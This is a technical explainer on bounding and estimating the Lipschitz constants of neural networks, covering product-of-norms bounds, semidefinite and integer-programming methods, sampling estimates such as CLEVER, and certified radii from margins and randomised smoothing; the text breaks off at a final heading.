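The simplest upper bound treats each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix M and adds a fixed vector. When we compare two inputs x and y, the fixed vector cancels, and the difference between the results is M(x − y). Its length is at most ‖M‖ times the length of x − y, where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The ReLU rule comes next, and it never moves two numbers further apart. The second layer can then stretch what remains by at most its own spectral norm, and so on to the last layer, K. Therefore

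L ≤ ‖M₁‖ · ‖M₂‖ · … · ‖M_K‖

Szegedy and colleagues gave this bound in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. It holds for any activation rule whose slope never exceeds 1, and a rule with a smaller maximum slope gives a tighter bound. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid, an S-shaped rule with outputs between 0 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, although earlier work had used 1. Using 1/4 lowers the bound for a network with ten sigmoid layers by a factor of about a million.

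Scaman and Virmaux extended the method to any program built from simple steps. The extended method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of consecutive steps and adds those of branches whose results are summed. For example, the bound for a block that computes x + g(x) is 1 plus the bound for g.

The only substantial computation is finding each spectral norm, usually by power iteration. This method starts with almost any vector v, multiplies it by M and then by the transpose of M, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round enlarges v most along the direction that M stretches most, so v turns toward that direction and the length of Mv approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and a starting vector of (1, 0), the length of Mv is 5 at the start, 6.672 after one round and 6.7078 after two. The spectral norm is √45, or about 6.7082.

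These estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because M stretches no vector by more than that norm. If the estimation stops early, the product of the estimates may be slightly too small to be a proven bound.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across a picture, and writing out its full matrix M would take a lot of memory. Scaman and Virmaux avoid this by computing the gradient of half the squared length of Mv, where v is a vector, which standard machine-learning software does automatically. This gradient equals v multiplied by M and then by the transpose of M.

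### Why the product is too large

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2. The product bound is therefore 2, but the true constant is 1. A slope of 2 would require both units to be on and to change the output in the same direction, but at most one unit is on at any input.

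Twenty such blocks in a row still compute |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore still 1, but the product bound is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

In larger networks, the mismatch is between directions. The product is exact only if each layer's output is stretched most in the direction that the next layer stretches most. An activation layer can weaken or remove individual components, but it can do little to turn one direction into the other. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the effect for an ideal case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then passes on only about 1/π of the stretch, so with five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product is about 97 times too large.

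Their improved method, SeqLip, finds the on/off pattern that produces the most stretch at each activation layer separately. It gives exactly 1 for |x| and for the chain of twenty blocks. They also tested it on small trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a fine grid of inputs gives a good estimate of the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
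|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is about five times the grid value with four layers and over a thousand times with ten. For the image classifier AlexNet, the product is about 36 million. SeqLip helps, but it can try every pattern only in layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers it uses a greedy search that might miss the worst pattern, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

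### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, a method that keeps the guarantee while treating all the layers together. It replaces each unit with a constraint on its slope. For a ReLU, the constraint is that between any two inputs, the output changes in the same direction as the input and by no more than the input.

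The |x| network shows how such statements combine into a proof. Let x change by d, and let the outputs of the two units change by s and t. The first unit's input changes by d and the second's by −d, so the slope limits give s(d − s) ≥ 0 and t(−d − t) ≥ 0. The output of the network changes by s + t, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

d² − (s + t)² = 2 · s(d − s) + 2 · t(−d − t) + (d − s + t)²

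No term on the right can be negative. So (s + t)² is at most d², and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

The proof depends on the two factors of 2 in front of the slope limits. LipSDP searches for such factors, called multipliers, in a network of any size. It finds the smallest number ρ for which ρ times the squared input change, minus the squared output change, equals the slope limits times their multipliers plus a remainder that is never negative. The remainder is never negative exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under that condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve, and the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant is √ρ.

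The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes, so the best ρ need not give the true constant. Changing one sign in the example gives the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x itself and has constant 1. The two units are never on together, but LipSDP can't express this. The slope limits alone allow s = d and t = −d, which would change the output by 2d, so LipSDP can't prove a bound below 2, which is also the product bound.

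LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per unit, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but usually gives a looser bound. A third version, LipSDP-Network, is invalid, although it seemed to be the most accurate. It adds conditions on pairs of units that rely on a false assumption, that equal changes in two units' inputs produce equal changes in their outputs. If one ReLU unit's input goes from 1 to 2 and another's goes from −2 to −1, only the first unit's output changes. Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021.

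Computation time rises steeply with network size. With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took Fazlyab and colleagues 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. They also bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. Each cut brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

### Solving one layer at a time

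Later researchers tried to avoid both the cuts and the single huge matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones and offered a setting that links units to get tighter values. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), only the version without those extra links gives valid bounds, for the same reason that LipSDP-Network fails.

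ECLipsE works through the network's layers in order. In LipSDP's matrix, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the large condition splits exactly into a sequence of small ones, one per layer. At each layer, ECLipsE chooses the multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program that uses the next layer's weights but not those of later layers. Leaving out the later layers can make the bound less accurate. ECLipsE-Fast doesn't use the next layer's weights either, and it computes a single multiplier per layer directly from a formula.

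Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that for n hidden layers of m units, LipSDP takes about n⁴m⁴ steps, ECLipsE about nm⁴ and ECLipsE-Fast about nm³. In tests on random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both finished. On a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds. ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers reached 300 units.

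Working through the formulas for the small examples gives the following bounds. The true constant is 1 in every column.

| Method | One absolute-value block | Twenty absolute-value blocks | Twenty blocks that each compute x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| ECLipsE and LipSDP | 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the product bound, but here it removes only half of the excess, measured on a logarithmic scale. All of these methods fail in the last column because they allow each unit's slope to vary independently.

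Researchers are still working to compute these bounds faster. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE is nearly as tight as LipSDP in experiments and that newer fast variants often outperform ECLipsE-Fast. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which restates the problem in terms of eigenvalues without changing the best possible bound. An eigenvalue method may not reach that bound in practice. When Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, an earlier eigenvalue method, it returned values 10 to 100 times the product bound on moderately large networks.

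An estimate close to LipSDP's can still be far from the true constant. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) compared LipSDP with exact values on untrained networks of increasing depth. The true constant fell sharply as they added layers, and LipSDP greatly overestimated it.

### Integer programming

Computing the exact constant requires working out which units can be on together. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, does this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Linear constraints tie that variable to the sign of the unit's input, and further constraints reproduce the gradient calculation. The solver looks for the input with the largest gradient norm.

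For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the constraints rule out having both units on, because x and −x can't both be positive. LipMIP therefore finds the true constant, 1. The solver avoids trying all 2^n patterns one by one by fixing a few variables at a time and dropping a whole group of patterns once it can show that none gives a larger gradient than the largest found so far. The worst case still takes exponential time. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the on/off variables take fractional values also gives one, and makes the problem much easier.

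LipMIP computes the Lipschitz constant exactly when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate or by the sum of absolute changes. Nazarov and colleagues tested it on networks with 64 units per layer and a limit of 60 seconds. LipMIP finished on networks with up to three hidden layers (192 units), and LipSDP on networks with up to nine (576 units). Jordan and Dimakis, who proposed LipMIP, thought it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers and intended it partly as a standard for judging faster methods.

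Jordan and Dimakis computed exact Lipschitz constants for networks trained on a synthetic dataset and found that a penalty on large weights led to a larger constant than no penalty, though one might expect the penalty to make a network more regular.

### Propagating bounds over a small region

A prediction near one tested input needs only a local Lipschitz constant, which is easier to bound in a small region because many units can't switch on or off there. Bound propagation starts with the range of each input coordinate and calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's input. A ReLU has slope 1 throughout the region if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if its range is entirely negative, so only the remaining units have uncertain slopes. A second pass combines the slopes and weights into a range for every derivative, which bounds the Jacobian norm and therefore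 the local constant.

For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, ReLU(x) is always on and ReLU(−x) is always off, so the method gives a slope of exactly 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Between −1 and 1, each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the bound goes back to 2.

Jordan and Dimakis compared a method of this type, FastLip, with the others on two kinds of small network. The first kind had 60 hidden units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They bounded its Lipschitz constant on regions in which each pixel could change by at most 0.1. The second kind had ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and they bounded its constant on the whole unit cube. The table gives the average time for the digit networks and the amount by which each bound exceeded the exact constant.

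| Method | Time, digits | Excess, digits (small region) | Excess, ten inputs (whole cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional values | 0.2 s | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | 63% | 388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | 114% | 39% |
| Product bound | under 0.001 s | 213% | 997% |

On the small regions, FastLip gave a tighter bound than LipSDP and ran about ten thousand times faster. On the whole cube, LipSDP's bound was much tighter, probably because few units stay on or stay off across such a large region. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product bound, because both are bounds for all inputs under the Euclidean distance, and converting them to a different distance makes them looser.

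Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combined the two approaches. Their method runs the network on the input at the centre of a ball and bounds how quickly each unit's input can change as the network's input moves. Suppose a unit's input is 3 at the centre, its Lipschitz bound is 2 and the ball has radius 1. The unit's input stays between 1 and 5, so the unit is on throughout the ball. With radius 2, the range would be −1 to 7 and the unit's slope would be uncertain. The method uses these ranges to narrow the slope limits for each layer, and puts those limits into the layer's semidefinite condition before moving on to the next layer.

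The time grows linearly with the number of layers. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the Jacobian norm at the centre, which is the smallest valid bound there. Because of rounding errors, semidefinite solvers sometimes return multipliers that don't quite satisfy the condition, so Xu and Sivaranjani's program checks them and, if necessary, uses a formula instead.

These methods work best on fully connected networks with at most a few tens of thousands of units. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that methods derived from LipSDP remain much less scalable than multiplying the norms. For much larger networks, the product of the norms is often the only one of these bounds that is practical to compute. It still requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, which the attention layers of language models may not have.

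## What can be measured by running the model on samples?

Bounds computed from the weights are too loose to be useful or too slow to compute for most large networks, so researchers also estimate regularity from a network's outputs and slopes at a sample of inputs. Sampling works on networks of almost any size, but it can miss the inputs where the network is steepest.

### Slopes at single inputs and between pairs

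The simplest method draws random inputs from a region, computes the Jacobian norm at each one and keeps the largest. No Jacobian norm in the region exceeds the local Lipschitz constant, so the result is a lower bound on that constant.

Jordan and Dimakis compared such estimates with the exact constants of their small networks. The largest of 1,000 random Jacobian norms was on average 42% too low for the digit networks and 33% too low for the networks with ten inputs. Nazarov and colleagues' method divides the region as it samples and chooses which part to draw each new input from, favouring parts that have already produced high norms, have widely varying norms or have few samples. With 60,000 evaluations each, this method did better than uniform sampling on small trained networks, whereas dividing the region into equal parts in advance made no difference. Within a minute, the method could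 handle networks with 11 hidden layers, two more than LipSDP.

A second method computes the ratio D(f(x), f(y)) / d(x, y) for many pairs of inputs and keeps the largest. This also gives a lower bound, since a pair it leaves out could have a larger ratio. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so testers can use it without the model's weights, or apply it to a table of data with no network.

When inputs have many dimensions, random pairs reveal much less about the Lipschitz constant than Jacobians do. The earlier linear score with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 has a Jacobian norm of 2.8 everywhere, which equals its Lipschitz constant, so a single sample is enough to find it. But two random inputs almost never differ in the steepest direction. The typical ratio of output change to input distance is 0.1, and even the largest ratio among a million independent pairs is only about 0.5. Weng, Zhang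 and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they applied a pairwise method from 1996 to a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The method implied that an attacker would have to change an image by 2.63 on average to get the label the network ranked least likely, but a real attack needed only 0.84.

### The largest slope and the average slope

Some researchers report the average Jacobian norm over a data set instead of the largest. The average describes how sensitive the network is at a typical input, while the largest estimates the worst case.

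Suppose a function is flat except on 0.1% of inputs, where its slope is 100. The average slope is 0.1 and the largest is 100. Testers who draw 500 random inputs have a 61% chance of missing the steep part. They would then report zero for both, which is off by 0.1 for the average and by 100 for the largest.

The average also limits how common steep inputs can be. If it is 0.1, at most 1% of inputs can have a norm of 10 or more. If the largest norm among 3,000 random inputs is 10, we can be 95% confident, as with failure rates, that at most about 0.1% of inputs have a larger one. Both limits apply only to inputs drawn from the test distribution, so slopes could still be larger at the points around those inputs, where an attacker would search.

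### CLEVER and its critics

Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the true maximum from the samples instead of settling for the largest value seen. Their method, CLEVER, estimates how far an image must move before a network gives it a particular wrong label. Let g be the score of the predicted label minus the score of the wrong one. The label can't change to the wrong one until g falls to zero, which takes a distance of at least g divided by its local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER uses an estimate of that constant:

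1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm of g at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a family of curves with a definite upper end, and the upper end of the fitted curve is the estimate.

This choice is based on a theorem about extreme values. If the maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms have a finite maximum. A standard statistical test found no significant misfit for at least 93% of the images on each network.

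However, a good fit to the observed maxima doesn't establish where the distribution ends. Weng and colleagues proved that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. Large enough batches would then almost always contain the largest value, so their maxima would have no stable distribution of the kind the theorem describes. CLEVER also samples almost entirely near the surface of the ball around the image, although attacks often succeed much closer to the image. In 784 dimensions, only about one in eight million points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 lies within 4.9 of its centre.

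Attacks can partly check a CLEVER score. If an attack succeeds at some distance, the safe distance must be smaller, so a score above the attack's distance is too high. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score was too high in this way for 15% to 25% of images under the Euclidean distance, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. On two other large classifiers, this was true for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small. It was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score for the second most likely label was 0.599 and the attack succeeded at 0.262 on average.

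Jordan and Dimakis found that CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be too low or too high, so it is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. With 512,000 gradients per region, the estimate was 37% too low for the digit networks, hardly better than the largest of 1,000 plain samples. For the networks with ten inputs, it was 28% too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled inputs, and CLEVER's estimate is the same as for a constant network. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow then replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. If each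 ramp takes up a trillionth of a step, 512,000 random pictures of 784 pixels have about a 0.04% chance of landing on even one ramp, where the slope is a trillion times what it would be without rounding. Goodfellow added that rounding errors inside a computer can unintentionally produce a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the method is for designers who can see inside the network. A designer who knows about the staircase can ignore its slope and take the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded input. With this change, rounding the images lowered the average score of a 121-layer network from 0.356 to 0.262 for random wrong labels, so the staircase no longer made the network look safer. The change handles flat steps the designer knows about, but it doesn't turn the estimate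 into a bound. Weng and colleagues also proposed a version that uses the slope at the image itself and the largest second derivative nearby. This version doesn't give a bound either, because the largest second derivative also has to be estimated from samples. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but without a formal guarantee.

### The discrete modulus of continuity

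Dölz and colleagues record the largest output change at each distance, which keeps more of the information in the pairs than a single ratio does. They call the resulting curve the discrete modulus of continuity. It is the modulus of continuity computed over only the sampled inputs.

The calculation starts with a list of inputs and their outputs, and a grid of distances. For each pair of inputs, the program computes the distance between them and the change in output. At every grid distance at least as large as the distance between the inputs, it replaces the recorded value if the change in output is larger. For example, if a function returns 0, 2 and 3 at the inputs 0, 1 and 3, the final values at grid distances 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 2 and 3.

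| Pair of inputs | Distance | Change in output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The curve is 0 for distances below 1, 2 for distances from 1 up to 3, and 3 from there on. The steepest line from the origin to the curve has slope 2, which is the largest ratio in the table and the estimate of L. The curve is 0 below distance 1 only because no two inputs are that close. Adversarial examples often lie closer to an image than any other image in the data set does, so the curve doesn't show how much the model's response can change at those distances.

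The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the 70,000 MNIST images form about 2.4 billion pairs. Dölz and colleagues therefore also give a minibatch version, which shuffles the inputs, splits them into batches and compares only inputs in the same batch. Batches of 1,000 reduce the MNIST calculation to 35 million pairs, or 1.4% of the total. The minibatch curve never lies above the full one because it uses a subset of the pairs.

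Running the same program on the correct outputs instead of the network's gives a curve for the data. For a classifier, Dölz and colleagues write each label as a list with a 1 in the place of the right class and 0 elsewhere, so any two different labels are √2 apart. The data curve is zero up to the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, and √2 beyond it. To measure agreement, they add up the gaps between the network's curve and the data curve, divide by the sum of the data curve's values, and subtract the result from 1. Identical curves score 1, and a network with constant output scores 0.

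A high score is only weak evidence about the network, because any network that gives the correct output at every sampled input has exactly the same curve as the data, whatever it does between those inputs. A high score doesn't imply accuracy either, since a digit classifier that swapped every 3 and 8 but made no other errors would also score 1.

### Results on housing, flowers and images

The first test used the California housing data, where a model predicts a district's house prices from eight features. For a network with one layer and no activation function, the spectral norm of the weight matrix is the exact Lipschitz constant. The sampled estimate was 1.11 and the exact value was 1.12. Over 100 random starting weights, the error never exceeded about 0.011. This was an easy test because such a function has the same slope everywhere, so there are no steeper regions for the samples to miss.

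Dölz and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with 3, 5 and 20 layers. The three-layer networks fitted the data reasonably well, explaining at least 70% of the variation in prices. The five-layer networks overfitted, explaining at least 92% of the variation on the training data and almost none on the test data. The 20-layer networks underfitted, explaining almost nothing on either. At larger distances, the curves of the well-fitted networks followed the data curve, and those of the overfitted networks rose above it. The underfitted networks gave almost the same output everywhere, so their curves stayed near zero.

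The well-fitted networks had agreement scores of 0.69 to 0.74. The labels for the other two groups appear to be swapped in the published results. The networks labeled overfitted scored within a ten-millionth of zero, as a constant output would, while those labeled underfitted scored from −0.58 to −1.29, which requires a curve far above the data's.

The table compares the sampled estimates of L with two bounds computed from the weights.

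| Layers and units per layer | Product bound | ECLipsE | Largest ratio over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 × 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 × 50 | 1,530 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5 × 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20 × 50 | about 10^12 | 0.057 | 0.0000001 |

The overfitted networks look more regular than the well-fitted ones if we compare the largest ratio alone. Only the full curve shows that the overfitted networks vary too much at larger distances.

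In three of these rows, and for a fourth network with three layers of 100 units, the sampled lower bound is higher than ECLipsE's supposed upper bound, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimated the constant, and report that its program had fallen back on ECLipsE-Fast. Since the theory behind both versions guarantees an upper bound, the more likely causes are a numerical or programming error, or a difference in how the two calculations scaled the data. Anyone can check the lower bound by running the network on the two inputs that produced it. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses sampling for this kind of check. It computes the gradient norm at 50,000 random points, and every proposed upper bound must be at least as large as the highest value found.

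The well-fitted networks scored 0.62 to 0.80 on Iris, a small data set of flowers from three species, and about 0.95 on MNIST. Untrained networks scored close to zero on both. The MNIST results for the other groups are hard to interpret because the accuracies listed for MNIST are the same as those for Iris. For example, the underfitted networks are listed at 33%, which is chance accuracy for three classes, but MNIST has ten.

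The MNIST experiment also shows how much the minibatch version can underestimate L. For a network with three layers of 50 units, the estimate rose from 0.179 with batches of 10 to 0.242 with all pairs. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the estimate for AlexNet was 0.0077 with batches of 10 and 0.0106 with batches of both 100 and 1,000. The run with batches of 1,000 took over seven hours but still covered less than 0.1% of the pairs, so its agreement with the run using batches of 100 doesn't show that the estimate has converged. The product bound is about 36 million. If it uses the same scaling of inputs and outputs as this estimate, which it may not, the true constant could lie anywhere in a range of more than nine orders of magnitude.

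### What lies between the samples

All of these methods can miss a narrow spike. Suppose that testers run a function at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and it returns 0 every time. The function could be zero everywhere. It could also be

f(x) = 1000 · (ReLU(x − 0.504) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.506))

which is a network with three hidden units. It rises from 0 at 0.504 to 1 at 0.505 and is back at 0 by 0.506. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but at every tested input both its output and its slope are zero. The largest Jacobian norm, the average norm, the largest ratio and the discrete modulus of continuity all come out as zero.

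There is only a 14% chance that 1,000 random inputs would all miss this particular spike. In ten dimensions, a spike confined to a cube with sides of 0.002 would occupy about 10^−27 of the unit cube, and no feasible number of random samples would hit it. The product bound for the three-unit network is 4,243, which is too large but necessarily accounts for the spike, because it is calculated using the large weights that create the spike.

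*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every possible input, although a lower bound with a stated confidence is possible. Similarly, *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) notes that a pairwise estimate for noisy data reaches the true constant only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

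A common remedy, which Strongin proposed in 1973, is to multiply the largest ratio by a safety factor. A factor of 2 is enough if the largest ratio is at least half the true constant, but the samples can't show whether it is. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (Murali, Rojas and Baumann, 2026) notes that the many refinements of Strongin's method all assume some regularity in the unknown function. It adds that the method in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) gives guarantees for a finite number of samples, but only under stronger assumptions.

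One could assume that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. L is then at most the largest sampled slope plus M times the greatest distance from any input to its nearest sample. But M is also a Lipschitz constant, that of the slope, and it can't be determined from the samples either.

The error theorem of Dölz and colleagues has the same circularity. Suppose every input in the region lies within r/2 of a sample. Write ω for the true modulus of continuity and ω_N for the discrete one. Then, for every distance t of at least r,

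0 ≤ ω(t) − ω_N(t) ≤ 3 · ω(r)

The theorem's error bound depends on ω(r), which is a value of the unknown curve. In the spike example, r is 0.01 and ω(0.01) is 1, so the theorem allows an error of up to 3, and the actual error is 1. Testers who saw only the samples would have estimated ω(0.01) as zero and concluded that there was no error.

The theorem is still useful when a bound on L is known from another source. If L is at most 2, then ω(0.01) is at most 0.02 and the error is at most 0.06. If every sampled output is zero, the outputs at two inputs a distance of 1 apart can differ by at most 0.06, whereas the bound on L alone would allow a difference of 2. Samples can therefore tighten the bound at large distances once something else has limited how much the function changes over small ones.

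A second theorem covers quantities computed from the whole curve, such as the largest ratio. For the Lipschitz constant, one of its error terms is 4 · ω(r)/q, where q is the distance between the two closest samples. In a region that the samples cover this way, q can't exceed r, so the term is at least 4 · ω(r)/r, which approaches 4L as r shrinks. Even an estimate of zero is within L of the true value, so the theorem gives no useful error bound for L. The largest ratio still approaches L as the samples fill the region, but testers can't use the theorem to work out how many samples they need.

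## How far around one input can an answer be guaranteed?

A bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant, combined with the classifier's scores at one input, gives a certified radius around that input, within which the answer can't change. The calculation takes one run of the model and uses the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

### From margin to radius

Suppose the list of scores F(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L under the Euclidean distance, and the margin at x is M. The answer can change only if another class's score catches up with the winner's. The shortest way there is for the winning score to fall by M/2 while the rival rises by M/2, which moves the list of scores by M/√2. When the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L · r. The answer therefore stays the same as long as L · r is less than M/√2, which gives

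certified radius = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the radius is 3/(√2 · 10), or about 0.21. Under the maximum distance, the √2 becomes 2, because the winning score can fall by L · r while the rival score rises by the same amount.

A loose bound on L can make the certificate useless. If the true constant is 10 but the best available bound is 1,000, the certified radius drops to 0.0021, even though the answer is just as stable as before. When brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the smallest possible change to a picture is one step in one value, or 0.0039, so the only picture within that radius is the original. AlexNet's product bound of about 36 million would give a radius of 0.00000006.

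Directly bounding how fast the gap between two scores changes can give a larger radius, because that rate is at most √2 · L and often lower. A local Lipschitz constant also works, provided the radius stays within the region where the constant holds.

A large margin guarantees little without a bound on L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 in a harmful direction reduced that margin to zero. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network's constant must therefore be at least about 100, and even knowing its exact value couldn't have given a certified radius above 0.07.

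### Networks built to have a small constant

Bounds for ordinary networks are usually too loose, so some researchers build networks whose product bound is 1 from the start. They use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so have a spectral norm of 1.

ReLU networks that meet this restriction can have much smaller slopes than it allows. The two-unit network for |x| has a product bound of 2, and scaling its weights to bring the bound down to 1 turns it into |x|/2, which halves the slope and any margin that depends on it. Designers therefore often choose activation functions that preserve the length of the input vector, such as taking absolute values or sorting the vector's entries.

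The largest networks of this kind have up to two billion weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a near-rotation at every training step and removing the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. Most image networks combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, but Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

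A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny margins. Certifying a radius of r requires a margin of √2 · r, so training penalises every example on which the correct class leads by less than that.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or infinite. It replaces the classifier f with a new one, whose answer at x is the one that f gives most often when random noise is added to x. The noise changes each pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the winning answer with probability p, which is more than 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the new classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within

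certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from a classifier that gives the winning answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other. No other classifier with the same p at x can lose its majority at a smaller distance from x. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the same side as x, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. As x moves straight toward the boundary, the winning share falls to 75% after a distance of 0.3 and to 50% at the boundary.

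Brau and colleagues point out that, for any f, Φ⁻¹(p) as a function of x has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The smoothing radius is therefore also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but here the designer sets the constant by choosing σ.

The guarantee applies only to the averaged model. The original classifier may still have an adversarial example right next to x, because a narrow region of wrong answers hardly affects the vote. To be protected, a deployed system has to use the vote, which requires extra runs of the classifier.

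The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, because p must be estimated from samples. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 10,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 9,000 of the 10,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.890 and the radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius is only 1.60, and using ten times as many copies raises that maximum only to 1.91.

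Hu and colleagues consider an error rate of up to 0.1% unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. But the error rate can be reduced without shrinking the radius much. In the example with 9,000 votes, raising the confidence to 99.9999% lowers the radius only to 0.60.

The number of runs is a bigger obstacle. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 per input for tight bounds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture.

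The classifier must also tolerate noise much larger than the certified radius. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the noise used to certify a radius of 0.64, with σ = 0.5, typically moves it by about 28. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier hasn't been trained on noisy pictures. An alternative to this training is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained the classifier on the cleaned pictures most likely to mislead it.

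### The best certified accuracies

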